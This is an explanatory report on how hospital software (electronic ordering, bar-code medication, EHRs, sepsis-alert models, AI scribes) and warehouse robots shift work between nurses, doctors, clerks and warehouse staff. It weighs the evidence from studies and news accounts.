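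*The Extent and Importance of Unintended Consequences* (Ash, Sittig and colleagues, 2007) reports a follow-up survey of how widespread the problems were. The researchers tried to contact all 561 American hospitals listed as having CPOE and reached 265, of which 89 did not have it. Representatives of the other 176 answered questions by telephone about eight of the nine categories. The researchers left out the ninth, the persistence of paper, because they no longer considered it a problem.

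Eighty-eight per cent of respondents rated changes in workflow as moderately to very important, compared with 72 per cent for additional or new work, 47 per cent for new kinds of error and 36 per cent for shifts in power. The ratings did not correlate with how long a hospital had used computerized provider order entry (CPOE), which ranged from six months to 25 years. If these problems arose only while staff adjusted to a new system, hospitals with older systems should have rated them lower.

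One respondent said that prescribers now did much of the ordering and documenting that support staff used to do. Another described the change as the same work done by different groups, and a third thought that most of the examples of new work were new only to the person doing it. Some doctors were upset because they felt they were being asked to be typists, while others were happy because they could find information quickly.

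It is hard to separate deploying users from affected coworkers here. Doctors are the deploying users of computerized provider order entry (CPOE) because they give it its instructions, but much of what it automated was copying that clerks and nurses did for them. Because doctors are paid more, the shift of work onto them would look worse weighted by salary than it does in minutes.

Some of the work went to people who don't treat patients. One hospital had about 50 people in its IT department supporting the system and still could not keep up with demand. Another had six people working on it full-time. Nurses also had to remember to check for new orders, and after a breakdown, staff had to enter their paper records into the computer.

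Computerized provider order entry also saved work. In about half of the comments on communication, respondents said there was less need to clarify orders, but in the other half they complained that people no longer communicated adequately. One respondent thought the system saved time overall but gave some people more work than others.

One person answered for each hospital, usually a member of the IT staff with a clinical background. Ash and colleagues acknowledged that such people might be too favourable towards CPOE and might not notice that power had shifted to their own department. The survey was also unlikely to include a ward clerk. It therefore provides good evidence that doctors took on support staff's work in some hospitals, but not of how many hours moved or what the clerks did instead.

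The extra data entry may still be worth it for doctors. Ash, Sittig and Dykstra (2007), in *Categorizing the unintended sociotechnical consequences of computerized provider order entry*, studied four outpatient clinics over seven months. They found that the system took doctors extra time to use but gave them more information during the patient's visit.

### Scanning drugs at the bedside

With bar-code medication administration, a nurse giving a drug scans it and the patient's wristband with a handheld device, and the software compares them with the record of what the patient is due to receive. This is meant to prevent mistakes, but it adds scanning to a task that nurses repeat throughout the shift.

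Researchers have studied bar coding mainly by watching nurses. In *Improving Patient Safety by Identifying Side Effects from Introducing Bar Coding*, Emily Patterson and colleagues looked for side effects that might cause an accident. They observed seven nurses at one hospital for 21 hours before the introduction of bar coding, and 26 nurses at three hospitals for 60 hours afterwards. Carayon, Wetterneck and colleagues (2007) had an engineer and a pharmacist observe 62 instances of nurses giving drugs at one academic hospital. In *Effect of bar-code-assisted medication administration on nurses' activities*, Dwibedi, Sansgiry and colleagues (2011) timed how long nurses in an intensive care unit spent on direct patient care, indirect care, administration and other activities under paper and bar-code systems.

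All three studies focused on nurses, so they are poorly suited to showing whether bar coding moved work between roles. If pharmacy staff had to relabel drugs to make them scannable, for example, timing nurses would not capture that work. Patterson's comparison also had no observations from before the change at two of its three hospitals.

*Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings*, published in November 2025, sets out the plan for a larger evaluation that should give a fuller account of what happens at the bedside. Researchers aim to observe nurses preparing and giving 1,200 doses in each of three hospital trusts, on wards that use bar coding a lot, moderately or very little. They will also analyse the alerts that the system logs and interview nurses and patients. Even this plan does not include timing work in the pharmacy.

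### Nurses who look after the computers

Nurses also do work that a diagram of how an order travels would not show. In *Caring for Computers*, Huang (2021) studied a private 1,700-bed teaching hospital in Taiwan that had used health information systems since 2007. She interviewed 25 nurses in five focus groups, and four other nurses and three informatics staff individually.

Four of the five groups reported printer problems every day. One nurse said that fixing a printer could take an hour or two, and another complained that nurses had to do the maintenance themselves. Nurses turned machines off and on again, sent documents to the printer on the ward opposite, or called the informatics department. Following the department's instructions by phone was slow because neither side understood the other's work. The nurses could describe only what they saw on the screen, which might not be the important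 part.

System crashes were more serious because the pharmacy could not dispense drugs without a computerized prescription. If a patient needed a drug urgently, the doctor gave a verbal order and nurses borrowed the drug from another patient taking the same one. They could not do this with blood products, which had to be requested on a printed form, and one intensive care nurse worried that a crash could endanger a patient's life.

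A printing failure could take up a doctor's time as well. One night a doctor prescribed a transfusion from the duty room, but the form did not print at the nursing station. Nurses had no permission to reprint it, so the nurse rang the doctor, who sent it again without success. She then rang the informatics department, which suggested that the doctor prescribe it again from a different computer, so she had to ring the doctor a second time, which she found embarrassing. Every focus group described having to chase doctors or head nurses to reprint documents.

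Patients could not go home until their doctor had completed a required step in the order system. Doctors often forgot this step and left the ward. Nurses could not do it for them, so they had to keep phoning the doctor while the patient complained about the wait.

Nurses had to queue for computers. One group counted ten computers for the doctors and nursing practitioners on their ward and one for the staff nurses. The nurses borrowed computers from colleagues they got on with, or left non-urgent work until the lunch break, when the others were away.

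Nurses ended up with these jobs in different ways. They thought they had inherited printer maintenance, which an informatics department might do. They had to make the telephone calls because the hospital had set up the software so that only certain people could reprint a form or complete a discharge. If a nurse could have reprinted the transfusion form herself, she would still have had a broken printer, but she could have tried another one without ringing the doctor.

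The nurses also saw a benefit, saying it was quicker to retrieve information from the database than to search through paper charts. But a software engineer responsible for the nursing system thought computerization benefited managers while giving nurses more data to enter. Grudin described the same division of benefits and work.

Huang's study covers a single hospital, and only 29 of the 359 nurses on the wards she approached took part. Nurses who were frustrated with the computers may have been more likely to volunteer. But she found the focus groups hard to fit around busy schedules, so the nurses with the most extra work may have stayed away.

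### Unseen work in three Swedish applications

Frennert, Petersson and Erlingsdottir (2023), in *"More" work for nurses*, found similar work around software that patients used themselves. They studied three Swedish eHealth applications: one for contacting a primary care centre online, one for monitoring kidney dialysis at home, and one for following patients with heart failure. They interviewed 75 healthcare workers, including 47 nurses and 17 doctors, and concluded that nurses did most of the work the applications created.

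Nurses took on some additional responsibilities. At the primary care centres, nurses who were already busy with telephone calls also had to send a first reply to online requests within half an hour. Nurses also had to monitor patients' data. A nurse using the dialysis application checked almost constantly whether a patient had sent something, whereas doctors mostly looked at the trends before a visit, normally every six weeks. When data was unclear or missing, nurses needed reassurance. One rang a patient who had stopped sending readings and learned that he had forgotten.

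When the data did arrive, nurses had to interpret it. Many patients who contacted primary care rated their pain at ten out of ten because they thought this would get them an appointment sooner, so the nurse had to work out how urgent the problem was. Nurses then edited the information and copied it into the EHR, because the applications did not transfer it automatically. They also taught patients to use the monitoring applications, sometimes making an extra home visit. When the technology failed, patients tended to contact the nurses instead of the developer's technical support, even though they had been given its details.

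Phoning a patient to sort out a confusing online exchange is *repair work*, which restores routines, information flows and working relations that a new system has disrupted. When nurses provided technical support, they were doing the developers' work. The daily checks are harder to classify because some of this extra work was extra care. Nurses valued being able to notice problems and contact patients without waiting for an appointment.

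At one of the three primary care centres, enough patients used the online service for one or more nurses to work on it exclusively while others handled the usual routines. These nurses said it saved time because patients took their own measurements and answered questions about their symptoms in advance. Some of the saving therefore came from moving tasks to patients. Some nurses also found the service more relaxing than the telephone, though they still had to move text into the EHR.

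The companies behind the applications put the researchers in touch with the clinics, so the sample may have favoured clinics where things were going well. The researchers also reread the transcripts to look for invisible and articulation work, which made them likely to find it.

### Interviews and net workload

Interviews can uncover work that nobody recorded. In a telephone log, the nurse's search for a transfusion form would look like three ordinary calls. In an interview, she can explain why she made them, what they interrupted and what would have happened otherwise. Accounts from people in other roles strengthen the evidence. A doctor told Frennert and colleagues that nurses were responsible for daily follow-up, and the Taiwanese engineer who said that computerization added to nurses' work had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

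Interviews cannot reliably show how much time the systems saved or added overall. People probably remember a morning lost to a printer better than the mornings when it worked, and few can say how long a task took on paper several years ago. Nurses also cannot report time that a clerk or doctor saved. Frennert and colleagues conclude that the applications increased nurses' workload, but their interviews support only a narrower claim, that nurses took on these tasks and their organisations overlooked them. Huang's interviews support the same claim about printers and crashes. Nurses in both studies may have lost more time than they saved, but showing this would require measurements from before and after the systems were introduced.

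### A ward round where nurses wrote less

Berger, Petritsch and colleagues (2024) found the opposite in *Paper-and-Pencil vs. Electronic Patient Records*, which timed ward rounds in the plastic surgery division of the Medical University of Graz in Austria. Observers recorded 191 patient visits over two working weeks when staff used paper, and 160 over another two weeks, three months after the switch to an EHR.

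| Median per visit | Paper | Electronic |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' documentation, share of the visit | 14% | 19% |
| Nurses' documentation, share of the visit | 13% | 10% |
| Doctors' documentation, seconds | 76 | 96 |
| Nurses' documentation, seconds | 115 | 83 |
| Doctors' interaction with the patient, seconds | 175 | 176 |
| Whole visit, seconds | 649 | 637 |

Documentation took up a significantly larger share of the visit for doctors and a significantly smaller share for nurses. Nurses spent 32 fewer seconds on it, which was also statistically significant, but doctors spent only 20 more seconds, which was not. Doctors spent about as long with patients as before, and visits did not get longer overall. When the researchers looked only at each patient's first visit, to exclude the effect of staff already knowing the patient, the differences in shares were not significant.

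Doctors' documentation time may have increased by more than the medians did, because Berger and colleagues treated a time of zero as missing data. They had documentation times for doctors in 121 of the 191 paper visits (63 per cent) and 133 of the 160 electronic visits (83 per cent). If doctors wrote nothing at most of the visits with missing times, they were also documenting at a larger share of visits than before.

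Staffing also changed. When records were on paper, two doctors attended 75 per cent of visits. With the EHR, two attended 45 per cent and three attended 36 per cent, while the most common number of nurses fell from four to three. Berger and colleagues interpret this as a difference in the staff each system needed, but they also say that routine scheduling affected who attended. If the third doctor was there because of the EHR, the system added more than ten minutes of doctors' time per visit, rather than 20 seconds.

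The study found doctors doing more of the documentation and nurses doing less, which makes it a useful corrective to the interviews. It cannot show that doctors took over what the nurses had been writing, because nobody tracked individual entries. It also timed documentation only in the patient's room, so either group could have had more or less to write up afterwards. Neither group liked the system much. Nurses rated its usability at an average of 41 out of 100 and senior doctors at 24, though only 23 people answered and the difference was not significant.

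Electronic ordering can also save nurses and pharmacists work by preventing errors they would otherwise have to correct. *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events*, a meta-analysis of 16 studies, found that electronic ordering was associated with 54 per cent fewer medication errors than paper orders. Preventable harm from drugs was 53 per cent lower in the six studies that also measured it. Most of the studies compared hospitals before and after the change, so other improvements may have contributed. The analysis did not measure staff time.

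People who have used CPOE may not want to give it up, despite its drawbacks. For *Lessons learned from implementation of computerized provider order entry*, researchers interviewed people at five community hospitals, and none wanted to go back to working without it. However, some older doctors and nurses appeared to have retired sooner because of the change, and people who had left were probably less likely to be interviewed. Primary care doctors had also begun handing their patients over to hospitalists, doctors who specialise in looking after people in hospital, and the work of entering those patients' orders moved to the hospitalists too.

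### Nursing studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent research on nurses has not settled whether EHRs save them time. *The Impact of Electronic Health Records on Nurses and Nursing Care* (Osman, Asah‐Ofori and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 studies from low- and middle-income countries, published between 2015 and 2024. The studies reported that EHRs improved nurses' documentation and access to information, but also that they increased nurses' burden, disrupted workflows and reduced interaction with patients. Some earlier research cited in the review found that EHRs cut documentation time by between 18 and 60 per cent, while other research found that documentation took longer.

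Thirty-two of the 41 studies in the review did not use validated instruments to measure outcomes. The review was about nursing, so it accepted studies of mixed groups only if the nurses' results could be separated out. It therefore leaves out any time that clerks or doctors gained or lost.

Some of the burden of documentation has causes other than software. For *Voices From the Frontline*, Alghamdi, Albloushi and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine nurses from Saudi teaching hospitals in 2023. Three documented their work on paper, three electronically and three both ways. They complained of too little time, inadequate training, frequent transfers between units, inconsistent practices and poor handovers, most of which could occur with or without computers. One nurse said that records had become easier to read and less repetitive. The nurses tried to improve documentation, but felt that their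 hospitals did not listen to them when making decisions about it.

Nurses still work around electronic medication systems. *I know I shouldn't but …*, a 2025 study of 106 nurses and seven people who helped introduce the software at two hospitals, describes an "inevitable tension" in using workarounds to be a good nurse. The Taiwanese nurses who borrowed drugs during a crash faced the same tension. Borrowing a drug may take only a few minutes, but it shifts risk onto the nurse who bypasses the normal procedure.

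## Who does the extra work when hospitals add AI predictions and AI-written notes?

Hospitals with electronic records can add software that predicts which patients are about to get worse, and someone has to act on the predictions. They can also add software that drafts a note from a doctor's conversation with a patient, and other people then have to read the note. Researchers have described in detail the work that predictions involve but have rarely timed it. They have timed note-writing carefully, but mostly for the doctors who use the software.

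### One alert at Duke University Hospital

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill. Treatment usually follows a standard protocol, but no single test confirms the diagnosis. Before it adopted a system called Sepsis Watch, Duke University Hospital in North Carolina tried software that warned staff about deteriorating patients. Nurses dismissed 63.4 per cent of its alerts, according to *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (Elish, 2018). *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2020) reports that for some patients a pop-up appeared more than 100 times a day. Sendak, Futoma and colleagues helped to build Sepsis Watch and decided a nurse should screen its alerts and telephone the doctor.

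Sepsis Watch went live in the emergency department in November 2018. Every hour, a model uses each patient's record to estimate their chance of meeting the criteria for sepsis within four hours. If the chance is above 60 per cent, a red card appears on a tablet held by a rapid response nurse, one of a team that deals with urgent cases across the hospital. A separate check runs every five minutes and shows a black card for anyone who already meets the criteria.

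The rapid response nurse reads the patient's chart and calls the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patient. Only the doctor can diagnose sepsis. If the doctor agrees that the patient needs treatment, the emergency staff order and administer the tests and antibiotics. The nurse tracks each item on the tablet for the next six hours and calls the department again if something is missing.

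*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, by Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, reports that on an average day about 14 patients met the sepsis criteria and another seven were at high risk. The nurse therefore had about 21 patients to look up and discuss, on top of other duties. Only 20 per cent of the high-risk alerts were correct at the chosen threshold. If that rate held for the seven high-risk patients, five or six of the nurse's calls each day were about patients who would not develop sepsis.

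It is unclear who the deploying user is. The nurse held the tablet, but recognising sepsis in the emergency department was the doctors' task, and the rapid response nurses had previously had little contact with those doctors. The nurses are better described as affected coworkers for whom the system created a new job. Not all the doctors felt they needed the help. The seven interviewed for *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) thought that senior doctors at a large teaching hospital were already good at spotting sepsis. The hospital had its own reason to want the system, because it has to report how often it completes the treatment protocol.

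### The nurses' repair work

In *Repairing Innovation* (2020), a report for the research institute Data & Society, Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins argue that a new AI system breaks some of the social arrangements around it, and that people have to repair them before the system can work. At Duke, the rapid response nurses did most of this repair work. They had hardly worked with the emergency doctors before, so they had to build a new relationship with them. Repair in this sense "is not about recovering a status quo", according to a Data & Society essay that McNealy (2020) quotes in *Sepsis Watch in Practice*.

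Eight nurses told Sandhu and colleagues how they handled their calls to doctors. They grouped several patients from one area of the department into a single call and avoided calling just before a shift change. Some nurses asked how the doctor was doing, partly to find out how busy they were. If the doctor was resuscitating someone, the nurse might have to wait an hour or two.

Before calling about an alert, the nurses also had to check the patient's full record to see why the patient had come in and what the emergency staff had already done. The designers had not planned this step. One interviewee called it "due diligence", and it helped the nurses show that they weren't making a cold call.

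The nurses still could not explain the score when doctors asked. The model does not show how it reaches a score, a limitation its designers had accepted in exchange for better predictions. "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm," Dina Sarro, who co-led the nurses, says in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*. So the nurse had to defend a prediction about a patient she had not seen, when neither she nor the doctor could check the reasoning behind it.

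Finally, the nurses had to handle differences in rank, because they were prompting senior doctors about a diagnosis. *Repairing Innovation*, a summary of the report (Royer, 2020), describes this as a reversal of the usual hierarchy. In the early weeks, some doctors asked who the callers were and whether the calls were about a lawsuit. The nurses kept their calls short and polite and did not argue. One said, "We're not here to contradict what they're already doing."

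The doctors had extra work too. Each call interrupted them, and they had to find the junior doctor and the bedside nurse to pass the message on. One doctor said that ordering a blood culture reliably led to a call within the hour about an infection the doctor already suspected. But the doctors preferred calls to pop-ups, which they were more likely to ignore. Duke later stopped requiring a call if the doctor had clearly ruled out sepsis or begun treatment, which saved time for both doctors and callers.

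Some nurses took pride in the new role and enjoyed the detective work, and one preferred it to turning and cleaning patients on the ward. Another thought it should go only to people who wanted it. The interviews may make Sepsis Watch look better than it was, because four of the 15 people interviewed had helped to design it and several of the researchers were named as inventors of the model.

None of this research shows how long the nurses' work took. An anthropologist did 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation, enough to establish what the nurses did and why. The project team estimated that building the system took about 8,000 staff hours, but gave no figure for the nurses' calls. The team's planned evaluation covered completed treatments, deaths, intensive care and length of stay. As an illustration, if reading a chart and calling the doctor took ten minutes per patient, 21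 patients would take three and a half hours of nursing time a day. That leaves out the follow-up and the other work the nurses would have been doing.

The cause of any benefit was also unclear. Hospital managers said care had improved dramatically, but Royer reports that Elish and Watkins wondered whether the nurses' calls had helped by keeping sepsis in the doctors' minds, regardless of what the model predicted. If so, a hospital that bought the software without assigning nurses to make the calls might get little from it.

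### Alerts on other wards

Duke had a nurse screen the model's predictions before they reached the department. In hospitals without this step, bedside staff do the checking. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, said in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. Hospital policy required bedside staff to assess every alert, which took them away from patients they already knew were at high risk. Kaiser replied that it tests its tools rigorously and leaves decisions to care teams.

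An alert can also shift risk onto a nurse. Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, was helping in an emergency department when the software flagged an elderly woman for sepsis. The charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw that the woman had a dialysis catheter and feared that the fluid would end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway, so he had to choose between risking harm to the patient and disobeying an instruction. He refused. A doctor who overheard them ordered a drug to raise the woman's blood pressure instead. The hospital would not comment on the case.

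Some hospitals have stopped using such tools. UC Davis Health tried a chest sensor called BioButton for about a year. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, said its alerts were vague and often led to nothing useful, and the hospital concluded that the alerts offered no clear advantage over its existing monitors. Hundreds of hospitals adopted an earlier sepsis model from Epic, an electronic records company. It sent so many alerts that doctors ignored them or hospitals turned it off, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory*. Epic has since released a new version.

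These accounts come from a few nurses, and people with a bad experience have more reason to talk to a reporter. Few studies have measured the extra work. A 2026 systematic review, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, cites only one study in which sepsis alerts increased workload and rates the evidence on such software as very uncertain.

Extra work may be worth doing if it saves lives. Fortune's *1 in 3 Americans who die in hospital had sepsis* (2024) reported that mortality fell by 1.9 percentage points, or about 60 fewer deaths a year, after two emergency departments in San Diego introduced a sepsis model called COMPOSER. The researchers compared more than 6,000 admissions before and after the change but did not randomize patients, so something else may have contributed to the drop.

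AI can also take over nurses' phone calls. At Mount Sinai in New York, an AI agent called Sofiya calls patients before a heart procedure to give instructions and answer questions. The unit's director told Scientific American that it had saved more than 200 nursing hours in five months, or about nine hours a week. But Denash Forbes, a nurse at the hospital, testified to the city council that nurses still had to check its work. If the 200-hour figure doesn't account for that checking, the nurses saved less time.

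### AI scribes and the doctors who use them

An ambient AI scribe records a visit and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor checks, edits and signs. The doctor is clearly the one deploying the tool.

The best evidence on what doctors gain comes from a randomized trial, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025). Lukac and colleagues assigned 238 outpatient doctors in 14 specialties to one of two commercial scribes, DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to usual care. The trial ran for two months from November 2024. The table shows the differences from the usual-care group, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

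| Outcome | DAX Copilot | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent writing notes | −1.7% (−9.4 to +5.9) | −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) |
| Task load, on a scale of 0 to 400 | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) |
| Work exhaustion, on a scale of 0 to 4 | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) |

Of the two AI scribes, only Nabla clearly reduced the time doctors spent on notes. Doctors with either scribe tended to report a lighter load and less exhaustion, but they knew they had one, which may have affected their answers. They used the scribes in only about 30 per cent of visits, so the effect on each visit where they used one could be larger than the average across all visits. They also reported that the scribes' notes "occasionally" contained clinically significant inaccuracies.

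A larger 2026 study, reported in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, compared more than 1,800 AI scribe users with 6,770 other clinicians at the same five American hospitals. Scribe users spent 16 fewer minutes a day on documentation, a 10 per cent reduction, but only 13 fewer minutes in the electronic health record overall, a 3 per cent reduction, which suggests that some of the saved time went to other tasks in the record. They also averaged half a visit more per week. Time in the record outside working hours did not differ significantly. The study was not randomized, and clinicians who take up a scribe may differ from those who don't.

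In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues analysed 10,344 emergency department visits at Stanford. When attending physicians used an AI scribe, they spent 73 fewer seconds per visit on documentation during their shifts and nine more seconds after their shifts ended.

### Whose time the researchers counted

All three studies timed the people who write and sign the notes, but not the nurses, medical assistants or billing coders who work from them. A finding that doctors saved 16 minutes therefore doesn't show whether their coworkers gained time, lost time or saw no change.

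Some of the studies also left out the visits where shifted work would be easiest to see. Preiksaitis and colleagues excluded patients whom one attending physician handed over to another, because sharing a patient makes it hard to tell whose time the AI scribe affected. This makes sense for measuring how much time the first doctor saves, but it leaves out the second doctor, who is one of the first people to depend on the note. The study also excluded visits with a human scribe, the worker whose job the software most resembles.

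*Beyond Time Saved* (Ekstrom, 2026) examined six published evaluations of AI scribes in use. Most measured efficiency and clinicians' satisfaction, but none systematically compared AI-written notes with human-written ones or assessed communication with patients using a validated instrument. Ekstrom proposes doing both, and also measuring effects on clinicians' reasoning and on different groups of patients. The article doesn't propose measuring coworkers' workload, although it warns that errors in notes can affect handovers, coding and later care.

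### Could scribes give nurses more to do?

The claim that doctors' scribes push documentation onto nurses appears mainly on software vendors' websites. None of these studies tested it, so it remains a hypothesis.

Longer notes could shift work onto the people who read them. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening*, a review of six studies, found that notes grew by 30 to 50 words in some cases, or by 542 characters. At 200 words a minute, an extra 50 words take 15 seconds to read. Five readers would together spend 75 seconds, enough to cancel out a time saving of the size measured at Stanford. A note opened by only one person would add very little reading time.

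An AI-written note can also record what the doctor said without making the intention clear. Suppose a doctor tells a patient, "I'll recheck your kidneys before changing your tablets." If the note lists a blood test and a new drug but doesn't say that the drug has to wait for the result, a nurse may have to call the doctor to ask when to start it. Such a note would be *workslop*, AI-generated work that looks finished but leaves the recipient to interpret, correct or redo it.

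AI scribes also make plain errors, and cardiologists describe several in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*. Their Dutch-language scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, meaning plant care, and the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient reported no fun. After one patient described their cancer treatment, the draft advised them to continue chemotherapy, which was not the cardiologist's decision to make. If the doctor using the scribe catches such a mistake, they correct it themselves, but if they miss it, a nurse, a pharmacist or another doctor may have to sort it out. Some scribes also draft referral and discharge letters, as *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* points out, so the person who finds the error may work somewhere else.

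More visits would mean more work for support staff even if every note were perfect, since someone has to book each patient, prepare the room and arrange the tests. An extra half visit per clinician each week is very little for one clinic, but across 1,800 clinicians it comes to 900 visits a week.

AI-written notes could equally save coworkers work. A nurse waiting for a doctor's note benefits if it arrives sooner, and a more complete note may save a telephone call. Notes do not always get longer. At Stanford, they were 690 characters shorter with a scribe. In one outpatient trial, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, assessors compared 18 pairs of notes and gave the AI versions an average of 37.06 out of 40, against 34.6 for the clinicians' own. The AI notes scored higher for thoroughness and organisation but slightly lower for accuracy. Eighteen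 pairs are too few to be conclusive, and the quality scores do not measure whether the next reader finished faster.

### Other doctors, patients and insurers

Doctors who receive notes from other practices have complained about their length. Health Data Management's *Tech shows it can pave cow paths with the best of them* collects replies to a specialist's post on social media. One doctor described getting 12 to 14 pages about a three-year-old who had a cold and then an ear infection. Another said it took five or more pages to find a line or two written by a person. But the original post was about notes generated by electronic records, and templates and copied text bloated those notes long before AI scribes existed, so scribes may not be the cause of every long note. One recipient found the notes useful for getting an insurer to approve treatment in advance, because they contained the wording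 the insurer expected.

In *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures*, a study of online posts, one clinician said that patients appreciated how much of their history the note captured. This is the clinician's impression, and the review of six studies found no significant difference in patient satisfaction.

The effect on payers is easier to measure because it appears in billing records. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,565 doctors at the University of California, San Francisco. Those who adopted a scribe had 0.8 more visits a week and billed 1.81 more relative value units, the units that American insurers use to price medical work. At Medicare rates, the extra units are worth $3,044 a year per doctor. The researchers could not tell how much of the increase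 in billing came from extra care or more accurate coding, and how much from upcoding, which means billing for more complex care than the patient received.

If insurers pay more, Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, expect taxpayers, employers and workers to bear the cost until insurers respond by auditing claims or cutting rates. Those responses could also reduce income for practices that don't use AI scribes. In October 2025 the insurer Cigna began automatically reducing many claims for complex visits by one level unless the notes clearly justified the higher level.

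Insurers' responses could also create work for billing staff, who may have to defend or resubmit disputed claims. Holmgren and colleagues found no change in the share of claims that insurers denied, which suggests that scribes had not added to that rework. But their data end in April 2025, six months before Cigna's change, and a claim paid at a lower rate may not count as a denial.

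## How do warehouse robots change the work of the people around them?

Online retailers can lay out a whole warehouse around robots, whereas hospital delivery robots have to find their way around buildings designed for people. In a *goods-to-person* warehouse, robots carry shelves of stock to workers at fixed stations, so those workers no longer walk the aisles to find items. Studies of Amazon link these robots to faster work and more strains and sprains. There is much less evidence on whether the robots also create work for people in other roles.

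### One order in a goods-to-person warehouse

Suppose a shop wants to sell a toy online. A robot brings a shelf to a stower, who puts the toy on it. The robot then parks the shelf among hundreds of others. When a customer orders the toy, software sends a robot to take the shelf to a picker, who removes the toy and puts it in a container. The robot drives off and the next one moves up. A packer then boxes the toy for delivery.

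On the robot floor, items fall off shelves and robots get in one another's way. Fortune (2019) described a worker who entered the robots' caged area to pick up the items and clear the jams, wearing a belt that signalled the robots to stop.

| Role | Work the robots remove | Work that remains or appears |
|---|---|---|
| Stower | Carrying stock to the right aisle | Standing at a station and filling one shelf after another |
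| Picker | Walking, hauling a cart and finding items | Standing at a station, reaching and bending, at a pace that depends partly on the robots |
| Packer | None directly | More items to pack if picking speeds up |
| Fault clearer | None, because the job exists only where there are robots | Retrieving fallen items and getting stopped robots moving |

Kowalski (2025), in *Unfulfilled*, describes pickers' work at an American online retailer he calls Sigma. In some of its warehouses, pickers work without robots. They pull carts that weigh hundreds of pounds when full, and they need several weeks to learn the work, including where everything is. With robots, a new picker could start after an hour's instruction. At stations in Sigma's goods-to-person warehouses, pickers can move only a few feet. Pickers start and stop the robot but have to wait for it before beginning the next task, and the system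 shows them their productivity as they work.

Pickers are only partly the deploying users. The robots take over their walking, but the company's software controls where the robots go. Sigma's senior managers decided which warehouses would have robots, using criteria that did not include workers' views. The buyer therefore has much more control than in the Danish hospital where laboratory technologists could choose between a robot and a porter.

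### Injuries at Amazon

In the main study of robots and warehouse injuries, *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, Ravindran, Burtch and Greenwood (2023) analysed annual injury records for 2016 to 2020 from 141 Amazon fulfilment centres, the warehouses that process online orders. They estimated that robots were associated with a 40 per cent decrease in severe injuries and a 77 per cent increase in non-severe ones.

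A severe injury in this study is one that makes the worker miss days of work, such as a broken bone or a bad fall. Robots could plausibly prevent some of these by taking over heavy lifting and long walks. Non-severe injuries include sprains, strains and repetitive-motion problems. They often lead to lighter duties, according to *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025), an account of the research from George Mason University, Greenwood's employer. A strain that stops someone lifting for weeks can therefore count as non-severe if they still come to work.

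The combined effect of the two percentages depends on how common each kind of injury was to begin with. A centre with 100 injuries of each kind would go from 200 injuries in total to 237. The total would fall only if severe injuries outnumbered non-severe ones by nearly two to one at the start.

*Same Day Injury* (2024), a report by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of labour unions, found that more than eight in ten of Amazon's seriously injured workers went straight to light duty instead of recovering at home. The Nation (2024) reported 5.1 light-duty injuries per 100 employees at Amazon, against 1.6 in the rest of the industry. An Amazon representative told the magazine that the reporting categories are "subjective" and that competitors report their injuries under different codes.

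These definitions help explain why other investigators seem to have reached the opposite conclusion about severe injuries. Reveal, a publication of the Center for Investigative Reporting, found that the rate of serious injuries between 2016 and 2019 was 50 per cent higher at Amazon warehouses with robots than at those without, Engadget reported. But Reveal counted injuries that led to job restrictions as serious, as well as those that led to days off, according to the copy of its investigation in the AI Incident Database.

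Suppose a conventional centre has 20 injuries that keep people at home and 80 that put them on light duty. If the first group falls by 40 per cent and the second rises by 77 per cent, the counts become 12 and about 142, and the total rises by 54 per cent. This is only a rough check, because the eight-in-ten figure comes from a later analysis of Amazon as a whole, but it shows that a robotic centre can have both fewer injuries that keep workers at home and many more injuries overall.

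Whether an injured worker stays home also depends on whether the employer chooses to offer light duty. If robotic centres have more light tasks, the same sprained wrist might keep a worker at home from a conventional centre but not from a robotic one. That would exaggerate both the fall in severe injuries and the rise in non-severe ones.

### Robots or speed?

Ravindran and colleagues attribute at least part of the rise in non-severe injuries to a faster pace of work. They tested this by examining periods of heavy demand, such as Black Friday and Prime Day, Amazon's annual sale. Customers bought 375 million products during the two-day Prime Day sale in 2023, according to the Senate HELP Committee's *Peak Seasons, Peak Injuries* (2024).

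Their test combines three comparisons: robotic centres with conventional ones, busy periods with ordinary ones, and sprains and strains with injuries such as cuts and bruises. The researchers found extra sprains at robotic centres in the busiest weeks, which points to the pace of work. More careful recording all year would not by itself explain that increase. The test cannot rule out every alternative, because Amazon may have sent more of the holiday orders to its robotic centres or hired more inexperienced staff there.

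The researchers also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon warehouse workers. People who worked with robots called the job "not physically exhausting" and "better than working at a legacy FC", meaning an older fulfilment centre. But some said they had to pick two to three times as many items. Some felt burnt out by the repetition, while others learned to "zone out".

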